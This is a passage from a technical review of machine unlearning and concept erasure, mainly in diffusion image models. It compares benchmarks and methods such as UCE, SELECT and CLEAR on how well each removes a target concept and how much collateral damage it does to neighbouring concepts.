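Before unlearning, the models answered high-scoring prompts more accurately, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51 between score and accuracy. After WHP, a method that trains the model to give generic answers, the correlations were weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After GA+KL, which directly lowers the probability of the unwanted text and penalises changes elsewhere, they became negative for every combination of model and subject, at −0.14 to −0.25.

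Shah and colleagues suggest that WHP hides knowledge without removing it, so well-connected facts remain easier to recover. GA+KL repeatedly changes the weights that related facts share, so the best-connected facts are damaged most. If this is right, entanglement hinders forgetting with WHP and helps it with GA+KL.

To test whether the link is causal, they rewrote prompts to raise or lower the score and compared the share of factual content in the answers:

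| Change to the prompt | After WHP | After GA+KL |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a low score | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| Lower a high score | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

All four changes go in the predicted direction. But the starting values for GA+KL don't fit a negative correlation, because high-scoring prompts began with more factual answers than low-scoring ones (0.37 versus 0.13).

The rewriting also changed more than entanglement. In one example, it added the name of the spell, two companions, a place and a battle to a sentence about Hermione casting a spell to protect her friends. The model could copy these details from the prompt without retaining any knowledge of them. The language models that judged the answers couldn't detect this, because they were given only the answer, not the prompt or the correct facts.

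## Are broad categories harder to erase cleanly than niche styles?

*Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* presents as an established finding that concepts like "dog" are harder to erase cleanly than niche styles, but it cites no experiment and doesn't measure E(c) for either. The invented numbers in an earlier section could show either as harder to erase cleanly, so the claim needs evidence from real models.

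Most of that evidence compares objects with artistic styles, which is a cruder comparison. The evidence suggests that broad categories are harder to remove completely, but whether removing them does more damage depends mostly on the erasure method.

### What "broad" and "cleanly" could mean

The links to pets, animals and the outdoors that the SCORE paper gives as its reason could reflect three different properties:

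- **Breadth** is how many kinds of thing a concept includes. "Dog" includes beagles and huskies.
- **Co-occurrence** is how often the concept appears together with other content. A saddle is a narrow concept, but it seldom appears without a horse.
- **Spread** is how many of the model's components help to produce the concept. A painter's style affects the whole picture, so it might involve many components even if people rarely request it.

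Erasing a concept cleanly, without damaging other concepts, is also different from erasing it completely. If a model no longer responds to "dog" but still draws beagles, the erasure is incomplete. Removing every kind of dog would make it complete, but it still wouldn't be clean if the model also got worse at drawing foxes. Breadth should mainly make complete erasure harder, because there are more versions of the concept to find.

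### Cars survive the erasure of "vehicle"

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested how a concept's breadth affects its erasure. Their benchmark, SEE, sorts 79 everyday objects into 11 groups, such as vehicles and animals. Each object has 64 prompts. One gives only the object's name, and the other 63 add a size, colour, material or some combination of these, as in "a small red wooden car". They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and generated four images for each of the 5,056 prompts.

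In one test, they erased the name of a group, such as "vehicle", and then requested its members, such as cars and red cars. A classifier checked whether each image still belonged to the group:

| Erased group | Unedited model | After erasure, range over six methods |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 95.7% | 91.6–95.4% |
| Animal | 92.6% | 89.7–94.8% |
| Food | 94.3% | 87.9–93.8% |
| Accessory | 91.7% | 75.4–81.6% |
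| Kitchen | 94.5% | 58.9–66.1% |
| Indoor | 86.0% | 57.4–62.2% |

In seven of the eleven groups, members still appeared more than 80% of the time with every erasure method tested. (The paper's text gives the number as eight in one place and six in another.) Erasing "animal" had no measurable effect on requests for particular animals, which succeeded 92.7% of the time on average.

Narrower targets were easier to remove. After Saha and colleagues erased a concept such as "car", the concept and its variants, such as "red car", still appeared 23% to 35% of the time, down from about 92%.

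This difference may depend more directly on wording than on breadth. The methods seem to have erased the response to a word, and a broad category can be reached through many other words. The prompt "red car" contains the word that the method targeted, but "car" does not contain "vehicle". A painter's style has fewer names, although a description of the brushwork might also produce it. Some of the groups are also strange categories, such as "outdoor", which includes stop signs and traffic lights even though they are not kinds of outdoor.

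SEE also measured damage to concepts outside the erased set. Accuracy on these fell from about 92% to between 53% and 68%, and the concepts most similar to the target were damaged most. For instance, after the methods shown in the paper erased "blue couch", the models could no longer produce a blue chair.

Erasure could also attach properties to the wrong object. After "couch" was erased, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce blue plants. Properties were misplaced in 35% of images from the unedited model and 52% to 61% of images after erasure. These averages don't show whether erasing broad targets causes more damage than erasing narrow ones, and SEE contains no styles.

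### Objects and styles under the same methods

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (*UnlearnCanvas*, 2024) compared erasing objects with erasing styles, using the same nine methods for both. They started with 20 photographs of each of 20 objects, including dogs, horses and trees, and used an online photo editor to render every photograph in 60 styles. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the resulting pictures, then erased one object or style at a time. They used a classifier to measure how often the other objects and styles still appeared when requested.

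Four of the methods removed objects and styles about equally well, to within seven percentage points, which allows a fair comparison of the damage:

| Method | Type of target | Target absent | Styles kept | Objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Style | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| ESD | Object | 92.2% | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| UCE | Style | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% |
| UCE | Object | 94.3% | 34.7% | 39.4% |
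| EDiff | Style | 92.4% | 73.9% | 98.9% |
| EDiff | Object | 86.7% | 48.5% | 94.0% |
| SalUn | Style | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| SalUn | Object | 86.9% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| Average of all nine | Style | 82.1% | 80.6% | 76.3% |
| Average of all nine | Object | 69.7% | 68.3% | 81.5% |

With ESD, UCE and EDiff, erasing an object did more damage to both styles and objects than erasing a style did. With SalUn, the reverse was true. Averaged over all nine methods, objects were harder to remove than styles, and erasing an object did more damage to styles than erasing a style did, but less damage to objects.

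What each method puts in the target's place partly explains this. After ESD erased an object, the images had no identifiable subject, looked like waves or trees, and lost much of their style. This also made "sea" seem unusually hard to erase, because the replacement images looked like the sea. SalUn teaches the model to draw a different, randomly chosen concept, so the style still has a recognisable subject to apply to.

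SalUn's scores may also overstate how well it preserves other concepts. It trains on examples of concepts it is supposed to keep, and Cheng and colleagues found that this protection didn't extend far beyond those examples. They used SalUn to erase Van Gogh's style while retraining the model on the benchmark's 20 objects. In the images they show, other styles such as "Ink Art" still deteriorated, as did ordinary scenes such as a kitchen.

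Three features of the benchmark limit what it can show about dogs and niche styles:

- **The styles are photo filters, chosen to be easy to tell apart.** A classifier recognised 98% of them in generated images. In a similar test with real artists' styles, a classifier recognised only 56.7%. Real styles have closer neighbours, so erasing them may cause more damage.
- **The objects have more training pictures.** Each object appears in 1,200 stylised pictures and each style in only 400, so a difference between them could be due to frequency.
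- **Every object appears equally often in every style.** The fine-tuning data therefore contains no special association between an object and a style. Such associations are part of the SCORE paper's reason for expecting "dog" to be harder.

More recent results also suggest that the poor scores for objects came from the methods. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that G-SAE, a method used with an addition called PER, removed objects from 94.0% of images on this benchmark while keeping 96.1% of the other objects and 95.9% of the styles. ESD removed objects slightly less often and kept only about half as much.

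### A narrower target can cause more damage

Zhang, Fan and colleagues also erased combinations, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style. This combination is narrower than either "dog" or "Van Gogh", so erasing it should have caused less damage if narrow concepts were easier to erase cleanly.

On average, the nine methods removed the target combination of object and style from only 56% of images. The models still produced the same object in other styles 39% of the time and other objects in the same style 32% of the time. When prompts shared neither the object nor the style, the models still produced the requested content 73% of the time. ESD removed the combination most often, at 91%, but retained the same style on other objects only 5% of the time.

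A narrow concept is still hard to erase cleanly if all of its parts also appear in other images. The methods had no good way to remove dogs in Van Gogh's style without also damaging dogs or Van Gogh's style in other images.

Breadth can still cause damage indirectly, because removing a broad category may take several erasures. SEE offers some evidence that separate erasures remove more, since erasing the 63 variants of "couch" one after another removed couches more effectively than erasing all 63 at once.

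Repeated erasures can add up to serious damage. When Zhang, Fan and colleagues erased six styles in succession, UCE's average retention fell from 81% to 29% after the second erasure. Some styles the methods had already erased also began to return. Nobody has run this test on the subtypes of one category, such as breeds of dog, so it is unknown how much damage removing "dog" one breed at a time would do.

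### How many layers does an erasure involve?

If a concept's spread makes it harder to erase, styles may be harder to erase than objects. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) reach this conclusion in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* by measuring which parts of the network produce the effect of an erasure.

They start with an original model and a copy from which a method has erased a concept. They move one of the copy's 16 cross-attention layers into the original model and measure how much the target weakens in the images. They repeat this for each layer, then divide each layer's effect by the total to get its share pᵤ, counting negative effects as zero. The measure of spread is

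N(c) = 1 / (16 · Σ pᵤ²)

If all the layers contribute equally, each share is 1/16 and N(c) is 1. If one layer has the whole effect, N(c) is 1/16. Multiplying N(c) by 16 therefore gives an effective number of layers. The researchers tested more than 70 concepts of each type:

| | Artist styles | Objects | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, N(c) | 0.702 | 0.635 | 0.229 |
| Effective number of layers | 11.2 | 10.2 | 3.7 |
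| Share of the top layer | 20.9% | 26.2% | 72.4% |
| Share of the top three layers | 48.4% | 53.9% | 83.6% |
| Share of the top five layers | 65.8% | 70.0% | 89.3% |

Zhang, Zhang and Liu conclude that styles, unlike objects, are not compact units that a method can edit locally. Their results support a weaker conclusion, because styles differ from objects by about one effective layer out of 16, and objects aren't compact on this measure either.

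Celebrities are the clear exception, but the researchers measured them with a face-recognition program and used CLIP scores for objects and styles. A face may suddenly become unrecognisable when one important layer changes, while a CLIP score can decline gradually. Noise could also affect the comparison, because counting negative effects as zero turns random fluctuations into small apparent contributions. If erasing a style changes the CLIP score less than erasing an object does, this noise would make styles look more spread out.

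The same researchers examined how damage varies with distance from the erased concept. For each target, they chose 24 other concepts, eight near it, eight at a middle distance and eight far away. If distance made no difference, each group would have a third of the damage. After style erasure, the near group had 34.5% of the damage and the far group 32.5%. After object erasure, the shares were 39.4% and 29.4%. A second measure of style change gave similar results.

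A test of only neighbouring concepts would therefore miss most of the damage from erasing a style. But these figures are shares of the total, so they don't show that erasing styles does more damage overall. An even distribution might mean there was little real damage, because small, random changes between two sets of images would also be spread evenly over near and far concepts.

### Are objects simpler than styles?

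*Empty Space* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) also argues that styles are harder to erase. Its method, SPACE, extends UCE by setting most of the cross-attention weights to zero. This greatly improved the erasure of styles and nudity from SDXL, but often wasn't necessary for objects and celebrities, which the paper calls simpler concepts.

They hypothesize that an object or a face occupies a definite part of the picture, while a style affects all of it through colour, tone and brushwork. Their comparison between types of concept relies on example images, such as six celebrities erased from a variant of SDXL. The hypothesis groups objects with faces, whereas the layer measurements put objects close to styles and far from celebrities. These groupings can differ because a concept that occupies a small part of the picture can still depend on many layers.

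For styles, Novello and Tonello do report scores. The table shows how often a CLIP-based test recognised each style after they erased Van Gogh's:

| Style | Unedited SDXL | After UCE | After SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh (erased) | 100% | 86% | 72% |
| Monet | 100% | 94% | 88% |
| Picasso | 100% | 98% | 58% |
| Watercolour | 100% | 98% | 92% |
| Hokusai | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Warhol | 98% | 96% | 74% |

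SPACE, the stronger method, did not fully erase Van Gogh's style, and it also damaged other styles. By this test, it damaged Picasso's style more than Van Gogh's, and Warhol's much more than Monet's, although Monet is closer to Van Gogh in period and technique. The damage to Warhol's style fits the finding that style erasure can affect distant concepts.

UCE's weak result here also contrasts with its result on UnlearnCanvas, where it removed 98% of styles. The two tests used different models, and UnlearnCanvas's styles came from filters, while those in SPACE's test came mostly from real artists. A method's success on one kind of style may therefore not predict its success on another.

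### Overlap doesn't follow breadth

The overlap estimates κ̂ from Wang and colleagues don't rank concepts by breadth either. They argue that "dog" has a high value, 0.89, because dog breeds occupy overlapping regions inside the model, while a castle's neighbours, such as palaces, are distinct types of building.

But "snake" scores only 0.37, even though its neighbours include cobras and pythons, which are subtypes too. "Car" scores 0.83, close to horses and bears. "Fish", which covers tens of thousands of species, scores 0.52, well below "dog", which covers breeds of a single species. A broad everyday word can therefore have low overlap, and the model's training or the chosen neighbours may matter more than the number of subtypes. Without estimates for styles, we can't use κ̂ to tell whether "dog" overlaps with other concepts more than a niche style does.

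### Should erasing Van Gogh also remove Munch?

Researchers have to decide what counts as damage before they can compare the damage from erasing objects and styles. This is easier for objects because their classification shows what an erasure should remove. A perfect erasure of "dog" removes beagles, which are dogs, but keeps foxes. Styles have no comparable classification.

Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove related styles, such as Edvard Munch's, and note that even the ideal result is often unclear. Suppose a classifier recognises Munch's style in 90% of images before the erasure and 60% afterwards. The drop of 30 percentage points counts as damage if Munch's style should survive, but if it should be erased too, the two thirds that remain count as leakage.

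The purpose of the erasure can help decide which pictures belong to the target. If the aim is to stop a model from imitating one artist, the target is pictures that people would take for that artist's work, and the model should still be able to produce other artists' styles. Amara and colleagues' benchmark takes this approach by counting the loss of similar artists' styles as damage. If the aim is to remove a visual effect, such as swirling brushstrokes, the target may include some pictures in Munch's style.

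Lu and colleagues also consider a one-way relationship, in which erasing Van Gogh removes Munch but erasing Munch leaves Van Gogh intact. This might make sense if one style derives from the other. Symmetric measures, such as the cosine similarity of two CLIP vectors, can't represent a preference for one direction. The overlap coefficient κ can differ by direction because it is a share of the target's own region, but it measures how the model represents the styles, not which ones a developer wants to keep.

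According to Lu and colleagues, no current method offers this level of control. They found that suppressing the concept itself tends to harm related concepts more than steering the model away from it. They tested ten objects and three styles but averaged their main results over all of them, so the results don't show whether objects or styles were harder to erase.

### Niche styles are not famous styles

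The SCORE paper's claim is about niche styles, but the artists in these experiments are mostly famous. Lu and colleagues used Van Gogh, Picasso and Warhol, and SPACE's main test added Monet and Hokusai. A famous style probably appears in many training pictures and captions, and on posters, book covers and mugs, so it may co-occur with other concepts much more often than an obscure illustrator's style does.

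*Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) suggests that common nouns may be hard to erase because they appear so often in the training data. In its tests, a rival method called SPM largely failed to erase "banana". The paper's own method used five passes through the data for common nouns and four for proper nouns such as "Eiffel Tower". But a banana differs from the Eiffel Tower in more than frequency, so this comparison doesn't isolate frequency as the cause.

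None of the other studies above does this either, and none compares famous artists with obscure ones. A better experiment would use a style absent from the model's training data. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of the model on 50 pictures in that style and another on 5,000, then erase the style from both with the same method. Before erasing it, they would need to check that both copies could draw the style. If a model can barely draw a niche style, erasing it may look clean because there was little to remove.

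### Which version of the claim holds?

The best-supported claim about the difficulty of erasing broad categories is that methods targeting a category's name often fail to remove its members. SEE shows this for several broad groups of objects. However, this finding concerns complete removal, and the test did not include styles.

A second version of the argument follows from the earlier lower bound, q − r. If, hypothetically, dogs appear in 10% of images from unrelated prompts and an obscure painter's style appears in 0.1%, removing every dog must change a hundred times as many images as removing the style. We should therefore expect erasing "dog" to reduce fidelity more, but because dogs appear more often, not because the category is broader. Nobody has measured these rates for dogs and niche styles in the same model.

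The SCORE paper's claim that erasing broad categories causes more collateral damage than erasing niche styles remains unproven. UnlearnCanvas gives it some support with ESD, UCE and EDiff, but SalUn shows the opposite pattern, and the styles tested are neither niche nor real artists' work. The evidence that styles are harder to erase cleanly is also weak, since it rests on a small difference in spread and a hypothesis drawn from examples. For now, knowing whether a target is an object or a style isn't enough for a developer to predict the damage, and they would have to test the specific concept with the specific method.

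## Can a better erasure method avoid the loss?

The damage from erasing a concept varies so much between methods that a better method might avoid most of it. No proof rules this out for neighbouring concepts such as donkeys, because the lower bound for image models, q − r, applies only to images that contain the target.

A new method can improve on an old one by choosing a different point on the same trade-off between erasure and retention, for example by accepting more leakage in return for less collateral damage. It can also improve the trade-off itself, by doing better on one side without doing worse on the other.

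### Changing the direction of the edit

Several later methods build on Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023. UCE replaces the matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values. Let W₀ be one of the original matrices, E the concepts to erase and P the concepts to preserve. UCE chooses the new matrix W that minimises

Σ_E ‖Wcᵢ − W₀cᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ‖²

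Here cᵢ is the text vector of a concept to erase, cᵢ* is the vector of its replacement (such as "art" for a painter's name), and cⱼ is the vector of a concept to preserve. The solution is

W = (Σ_E W₀cᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ) · A⁻¹, where A = Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ

The formula shows how damage spreads. Suppose "horse", with vector c, is the only concept to erase. Rearranging gives the change in output for any other concept with vector n:

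(W − W₀)n = (cᵀA⁻¹n) · W₀(c* − c)

Every concept therefore moves in the same direction, from the horse towards its replacement, and the number cᵀA⁻¹n sets how far. If the method has no named concepts to preserve, only a penalty λ‖W − W₀‖² on changes to the matrix, this number is cᵀn/(1 + λ) for vectors of length 1. If "horse" and "donkey" have an inner product of 0.9 and λ = 0.1, the horse gets 91% of the intended change and the donkey gets 82%.

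Adding "donkey" to the preserved set protects it. A matrix can send two vectors to any two outputs unless the vectors lie on the same line, so the edit can change the horse fully and leave the donkey unchanged. The edit then acts only on the part of the horse's vector at right angles to the donkey's. That part has a length of 0.44, so the edit must amplify it about 2.3 times. An unlisted concept whose vector points in that direction would move more than twice as far as the horse, so protecting one neighbour can shift the damage to another concept.

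Erasing many concepts at once can also degrade the model's images in general. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and preserved the rest. Image quality held steady up to 100 erasures, but at 500 the FID on COCO captions was 72.4, compared with 14.5 for the original model, and the CLIP score had fallen from 31.3 to 21.1. Stable Diffusion v1.4's text vectors have 768 entries, so one matrix can't in general meet 1,000 separate requirements exactly.

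CARE, the method in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, applies the idea of a safer direction while the model generates an image. It modifies an earlier method called AdaVD, which takes each token's value vector v and removes the part that points along the target's value vector t. This also removes whatever the target shares with other concepts. CARE replaces t with

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

The rows of B are the value vectors of M retained concepts, called anchors, and M is normally six. The inverse shrinks the parts of t that are prominent in the anchors, and a smaller γ shrinks them more. CARE then changes each value vector to

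v′ = v − δ · (⟨d, v⟩ / ⟨d, d⟩) · d

where δ is a gate that stays close to zero unless v resembles the target.

An invented example with two-entry vectors shows the effect. The first entry stands for features that horses and donkeys share, and the second for features that only horses have. The horse is (0.8, 0.6), and the donkey, the only anchor, is (1, 0). The gate is fully open.

| Setting | Horse becomes | Donkey becomes |
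|---|---|---|
| Very large γ (same as AdaVD) | (0, 0) | (0.36, −0.48) |
| γ = 0.25 | (0.60, −0.16) | (0.93, −0.25) |
| γ close to 0 | (0.80, 0) | (1, 0) |

With γ close to zero, the donkey survives intact, but the horse keeps all the features it shares with the donkey. Whether this counts as erasure depends on whether people still see a horse in the result. Erasing the target while protecting the anchors also requires the target to have a part that the anchors lack. If a zebra at (0.6, 0.8) were added as a second anchor, the anchors would span the whole plane and no direction would belong to the horse alone. Real value vectors have hundreds of entries, so six anchors nearly always leave part of the target outside their span, but that part may contain little of what makes the target recognisable.

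The paper tests the effect of γ on two celebrities. It describes Bruce Lee as separable from other celebrities and Melania Trump as entangled with them, but it reports no measure of entanglement. Lower values are better in every column.

| Setting | Bruce Lee, CLIP score | Tom Cruise, FID | Melania Trump, CLIP score | Anne Hathaway, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaVD | 18.95 | 11.72 | 22.33 | 6.93 |
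| γ = 0.10 | 30.01 | 4.42 | 29.39 | 4.35 |
| γ = 0.20 | 17.19 | 6.53 | 21.59 | 5.09 |
| γ = 1.00 | 17.65 | 10.06 | 20.99 | 5.33 |

At γ = 0.10, CARE hardly erases anything, since the unedited model scores about 30 for both people. At 0.20, it beats AdaVD on both erasure and preservation, which improves the trade-off itself. The advantage is less certain for the entangled target. In the paper's larger test, CARE still erased Melania Trump better than AdaVD, but it changed images of Anne Hathaway slightly more (an FID of 6.85 against 6.52).

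Choosing anchors closely related to Bruce Lee weakened his erasure (a CLIP score of 22.88 instead of 17.19) and increased the damage to Tom Cruise. The method therefore works less well when the protected concepts are very close to the target, which is where protection is most needed.

The results for cartoon characters conflict. When CARE erased Snoopy, the FID for SpongeBob was 7.4, better than AdaVD's 8.6. But SpongeBob's CLIP score fell from 27.3 to 22.7, about half as much as Snoopy's, while AdaVD left it almost unchanged. Such a large drop is hard to reconcile with such a low FID, and SpongeBob's CLIP score was 27.2 when CARE erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, so the 22.7 may be a mistake. In that joint test, CARE did less damage than AdaVD but removed Mickey less thoroughly, so it was not a clear improvement.

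*OrthoEraser* (2026) switches off the model's internal features that respond to the target concept and checks which other features change as a result. It then projects the edit into a direction that should leave those other features unchanged.

### Changing the replacement and the protected concepts

With UCE, someone must specify which concepts to preserve. Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, search for these concepts automatically. They first measured which concepts an erasure damages most. Erasing "nudity" mainly affected prompts such as "women", "men" and "person", while erasing "garbage truck" affected boats, cars and buses. Neutral prompts such as "a photo", which earlier methods had tried to preserve, changed relatively little, so preserving them does little to protect the concepts at risk.

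At each training step, their method finds the concept cₐ that the edit has disturbed most, then adjusts the weights to reduce

‖ε̂′(c) − ε̂(∅)‖² + λ‖ε̂′(cₐ) − ε̂(cₐ)‖²

where ε̂ is the original model's noise prediction and ε̂′ the edited model's. The first term makes the target c behave like a neutral prompt, and the second restores cₐ. A free search through text vectors soon ended up at plain backgrounds in the target's colours, so Bui and colleagues restricted the search to combinations of real words.

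Much the same team then studied the replacement in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025). They chose 25 objects in five groups of related things, such as five breeds of dog and five musical instruments. They erased one object at a time and generated 500 images of each of the 25.

The damage fell mostly within the target's own group, and erasing one object could harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. Almost every erasure damaged "bell cote" and "oboe", although most of the targets were unrelated to them. The original model drew both correctly only about 60% of the time, so weakly learned concepts may be fragile regardless of their entanglement. Tests that use easy control concepts, such as houses, could therefore miss this kind of damage.

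The team also compared seven replacements for the same target. A synonym did the least damage but barely erased anything. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as an empty prompt. The best replacement was a close relative, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer. Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), looks for such a replacement cₜ by maximising

‖ε̂′(c) − ε̂(cₜ)‖² + λ‖ε̂′(cₜ) − ε̂(cₜ)‖²

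while the weights change to minimise it. The first term steers the search away from synonyms, because a synonym's noise prediction is too similar to the target's. The second favours concepts that the edit disturbs, which tend to be the target's relatives.

Both papers erased five of ten object classes at once and checked whether a classifier still recognised the other five:

| Method | Erased classes absent | Other classes recognised |
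|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.0% | 78.0% |
| UCE | 100% | 23.4% |
| ESD | 95.5% | 41.2% |
| Adversarial preservation | 98.6% | 55.2% |
| AGE | 98.1% | 73.6% |

Both new methods improved erasure and preservation compared with ESD. AGE also recovered most of the preservation that the other methods had lost, though it erased half a percentage point less than adversarial preservation. But few of the ten classes, which include a church, a golf ball, a chain saw and a fish, are closely related, so the test mainly measures general damage rather than damage due to entanglement.

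Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SELECT*, come closer to the problem of neighbours. They look for a "sibling" of the target, a concept in the same category that excludes the target's defining features. For ten targets, they kept the erasure settings the same and changed only the type of replacement. The figures show how far each score fell, as a share of its original value:

| Replacement | Example for "cat" | Target | Neighbours | Wider set of concepts |
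|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps with target | kitten | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Looks similar | lynx | 10.1% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Generic or empty | animal | 12.9% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Sibling | rabbit | 15.5% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Unrelated | airplane | 25.3% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

Sibling replacements gave stronger erasure and did less damage than generic ones, a small improvement in the trade-off. Unrelated replacements gave the strongest erasure but did the most damage, so choosing between them and siblings means weighing erasure against damage. These results partly disagree with the AGE study, in which unrelated and empty replacements performed about equally. The two studies used different test concepts and measures.

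SELECT automates the choice of sibling. A language model suggests candidates, and a second language model rejects those associated with the same words as the target. This should reduce leakage from setting. If "blood" were replaced with something else associated with wounds and stains, a prompt about a wound might still produce blood. SELECT then ranks the remaining candidates by how naturally they fit into sentences written for the target. It uses the best one as the replacement and protects the next few from erasure. For "dog", it chose "cat" as the replacement and protected wolves, raccoons, lions, tigers and zebras.

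Zhang and colleagues combined SELECT with SPEED, a closed-form erasure method, and tested nine targets:

| Replacement | Target recognised | Target recognised from synonyms | Neighbours recognised | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 45.9% | 49.5% | 91.4% | 94.6% |
| "Ground" | 35.6% | 44.1% | 91.6% | 94.6% |
| SELECT | 0.5% | 7.6% | 92.5% | 97.0% |

Erasure was much better with SELECT, especially for broad targets, and preservation didn't suffer. With an empty prompt as the replacement, the classifier still recognised "dog" in 97.5% of images but "corgi" in only 17.5%. With SELECT, the figures were 3% and 0%. However, SELECT also protected the target's neighbours, while the fixed replacements came with a list of random protected concepts, so the table doesn't show how much the sibling contributed by itself.

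In other tests, SELECT improved erasure but preserved other content less well. With MACE as the erasure method, a celebrity detector recognised erased people in 1.6% of images instead of 2.5%, but it also recognised retained people less often, in 76.9% instead of 79.0%. With SPEED erasing nudity, detections of exposed body parts fell from 75 to 15, while the FID on ordinary captions rose from 25.8 to 31.6. Zhang and colleagues also point out that SELECT handles each target separately. If a developer erases many similar artists, the best sibling for one artist may be erased next.

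TICoE, the method in *Beyond Text Prompts*, describes the target concept more precisely by using many phrasings and some images. A language model writes variations such as "gothic church" and "church tower". At each training step, TICoE averages their text vectors with random positive weights, so that it erases the region between the phrasings rather than a single point. It also encodes reference images of the target at three scales. The aim is to separate the target from things that only have a similar shape or setting.

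The table compares TICoE with two other methods. Co-Erasing also uses pictures but not this mixture of phrasings.

| | Unedited | ESD | Co-Erasing | TICoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun erased: success of one adversarial attack | – | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Gun erased: camera preserved | 92.5% | 68.3% | 39.7% | 92.1% |
| Gun erased: umbrella preserved | 96.3% | 92.6% | 55.6% | 96.3% |
| Tench erased: goldfish preserved | 98.2% | 75.9% | 48.2% | 96.3% |

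These results suggest a large shift in the trade-off. The goldfish is the most informative case because it looks like the tench, a freshwater fish in the same family. But the paper tests only three related concepts for each of these two targets and, judging by the percentages, uses about 50 to 65 images per concept, so a gap of two points could come from a single image. Cameras and umbrellas are also fairly distant from guns, so toy guns, water pistols and power drills would be a harder test.

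The paper also tests TICoE with parts removed. Without the mixture of phrasings, the attack succeeded 38% of the time, and without the multi-scale encoding of the images, it succeeded 16% of the time. Both parts therefore strengthen the erasure. These tests didn't include the related concepts, so they can't show which part preserved the goldfish concept.

### Changing the objective

Protecting a list of concepts can make a method look better than it is if the test uses the same list. SalUn, for example, repaired the objects it retrained on but not other styles or ordinary scenes. MiM-MU, the method of Cheng and colleagues, does no retraining on retained data. It minimises the squared form of the information estimate for the target's name, which in essence means reducing

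‖ε̂′(xₜ, t, c) − ε̂(xₜ, t, ∅)‖²

This has the same form as the first term in adversarial preservation, with an empty prompt as the replacement. The connection with mutual information gives a reason to use an empty prompt, but it doesn't mean that doing so preserves neighbours well. AGE and SELECT both did better when the replacement was a closely related concept.

The expression also has no term for donkeys, so if the same weights help to produce both animals, lowering the loss for horses can still change the model's images of donkeys. The earlier test on bird species is consistent with this, because MiM-MU preserved neighbouring species less well than SalUn, which had retrained on images of them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with correlated concepts.

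Avoiding a repair step therefore makes the evaluation fairer, because the method can't favour concepts that will later appear in the test. It doesn't by itself solve the problem of entangled neighbours. Explicit protection still works better for them, at least for those chosen for protection.

### Changing the layer or the denoising step

Horses and donkeys may be easier to tell apart in some layers than in others. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses this idea to erase concepts from text-to-video models. Its method, CLEAR, automatically chooses one layer of the text encoder to edit for each target.

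CLEAR starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in the target, such as "a stunt performer with a parachute over a desert landscape" and the same prompt without the parachute. A network called a sparse autoencoder translates the encoder's activations into a much longer list of features, few of which are active at once. CLEAR gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1, which is lower if the feature is also active for prompts without the target. It then searches for the layer that minimises

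log(1 + S_shared / S_specific)

where S_specific is the total activity of features specific to the target, and S_shared is the activity of features that other prompts also use. During generation, CLEAR subtracts the target-specific part from the chosen layer's activation.

In tests on ten objects in the video model Wan2.2, the method reduced the share of frames showing the target object from 61.8% to 12.8%, while the best competing method reduced it to 24.5%. A score for how well the videos matched their prompts fell from 0.249 to 0.190, about the same as with the competing method. Some of this drop is desirable, because the prompts included the target object and a video that leaves it out matches its prompt less well.

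A separate test, which edited one layer at a time to erase nudity, shows how much the choice of layer can matter. The table gives results for six of the eleven layers tested, with the prompt-match score multiplied by 100.

| Edited layer | Frames with nudity | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 23.1 |
| 6 | 1.9% | 10.2 |
| 8 | 11.2% | 9.6 |
| 14 | 1.5% | 7.4 |
| 18 | 32.9% | 19.3 |
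| 20 | 13.4% | 16.5 |
| 22 | 28.0% | 18.5 |

Layers 8 and 20 removed nearly the same amount of nudity, but layer 20 kept a much better match, so the choice of layer can reduce the loss. Most of the other differences between layers are trade-offs between removal and match, and the layers that removed the most nudity also lost more than half of the match.

CLEAR selected layer 18, but the results for that layer disagree. In the main results, nudity remained in 11.1% of frames with a match of 17.5, which would beat every layer in the table that removed a similar amount of nudity. In the layer-by-layer test, the figures were 32.9% and 19.3, which is just a gentler erasure. A difference in edit strength may explain the disagreement, since raising the strength setting from 8 to 12 cut nudity from 28.4% to 3.2% of frames and lowered the match from 19.4 to 9.3.

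How well a layer separates a concept also isn't enough to identify the best layer to edit. A linear classifier could distinguish prompts with nudity from prompts without it at every depth, with an error rate of about 4% in the early layers and 0.5% in the late ones. Yet edits to several early layers removed far more nudity than edits to late layers. Better separation seems to help preserve the rest of the video more than it helps remove the target.

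Xie and colleagues measure preservation with videos made for prompts that request the target, so their results don't show what happens to neighbouring concepts. CLEAR's weights should protect features that appear in its prompts that don't mention the target. But if the target is horses and those prompts never mention donkeys, CLEAR will treat features that only horses and donkeys share as specific to horses and remove them.

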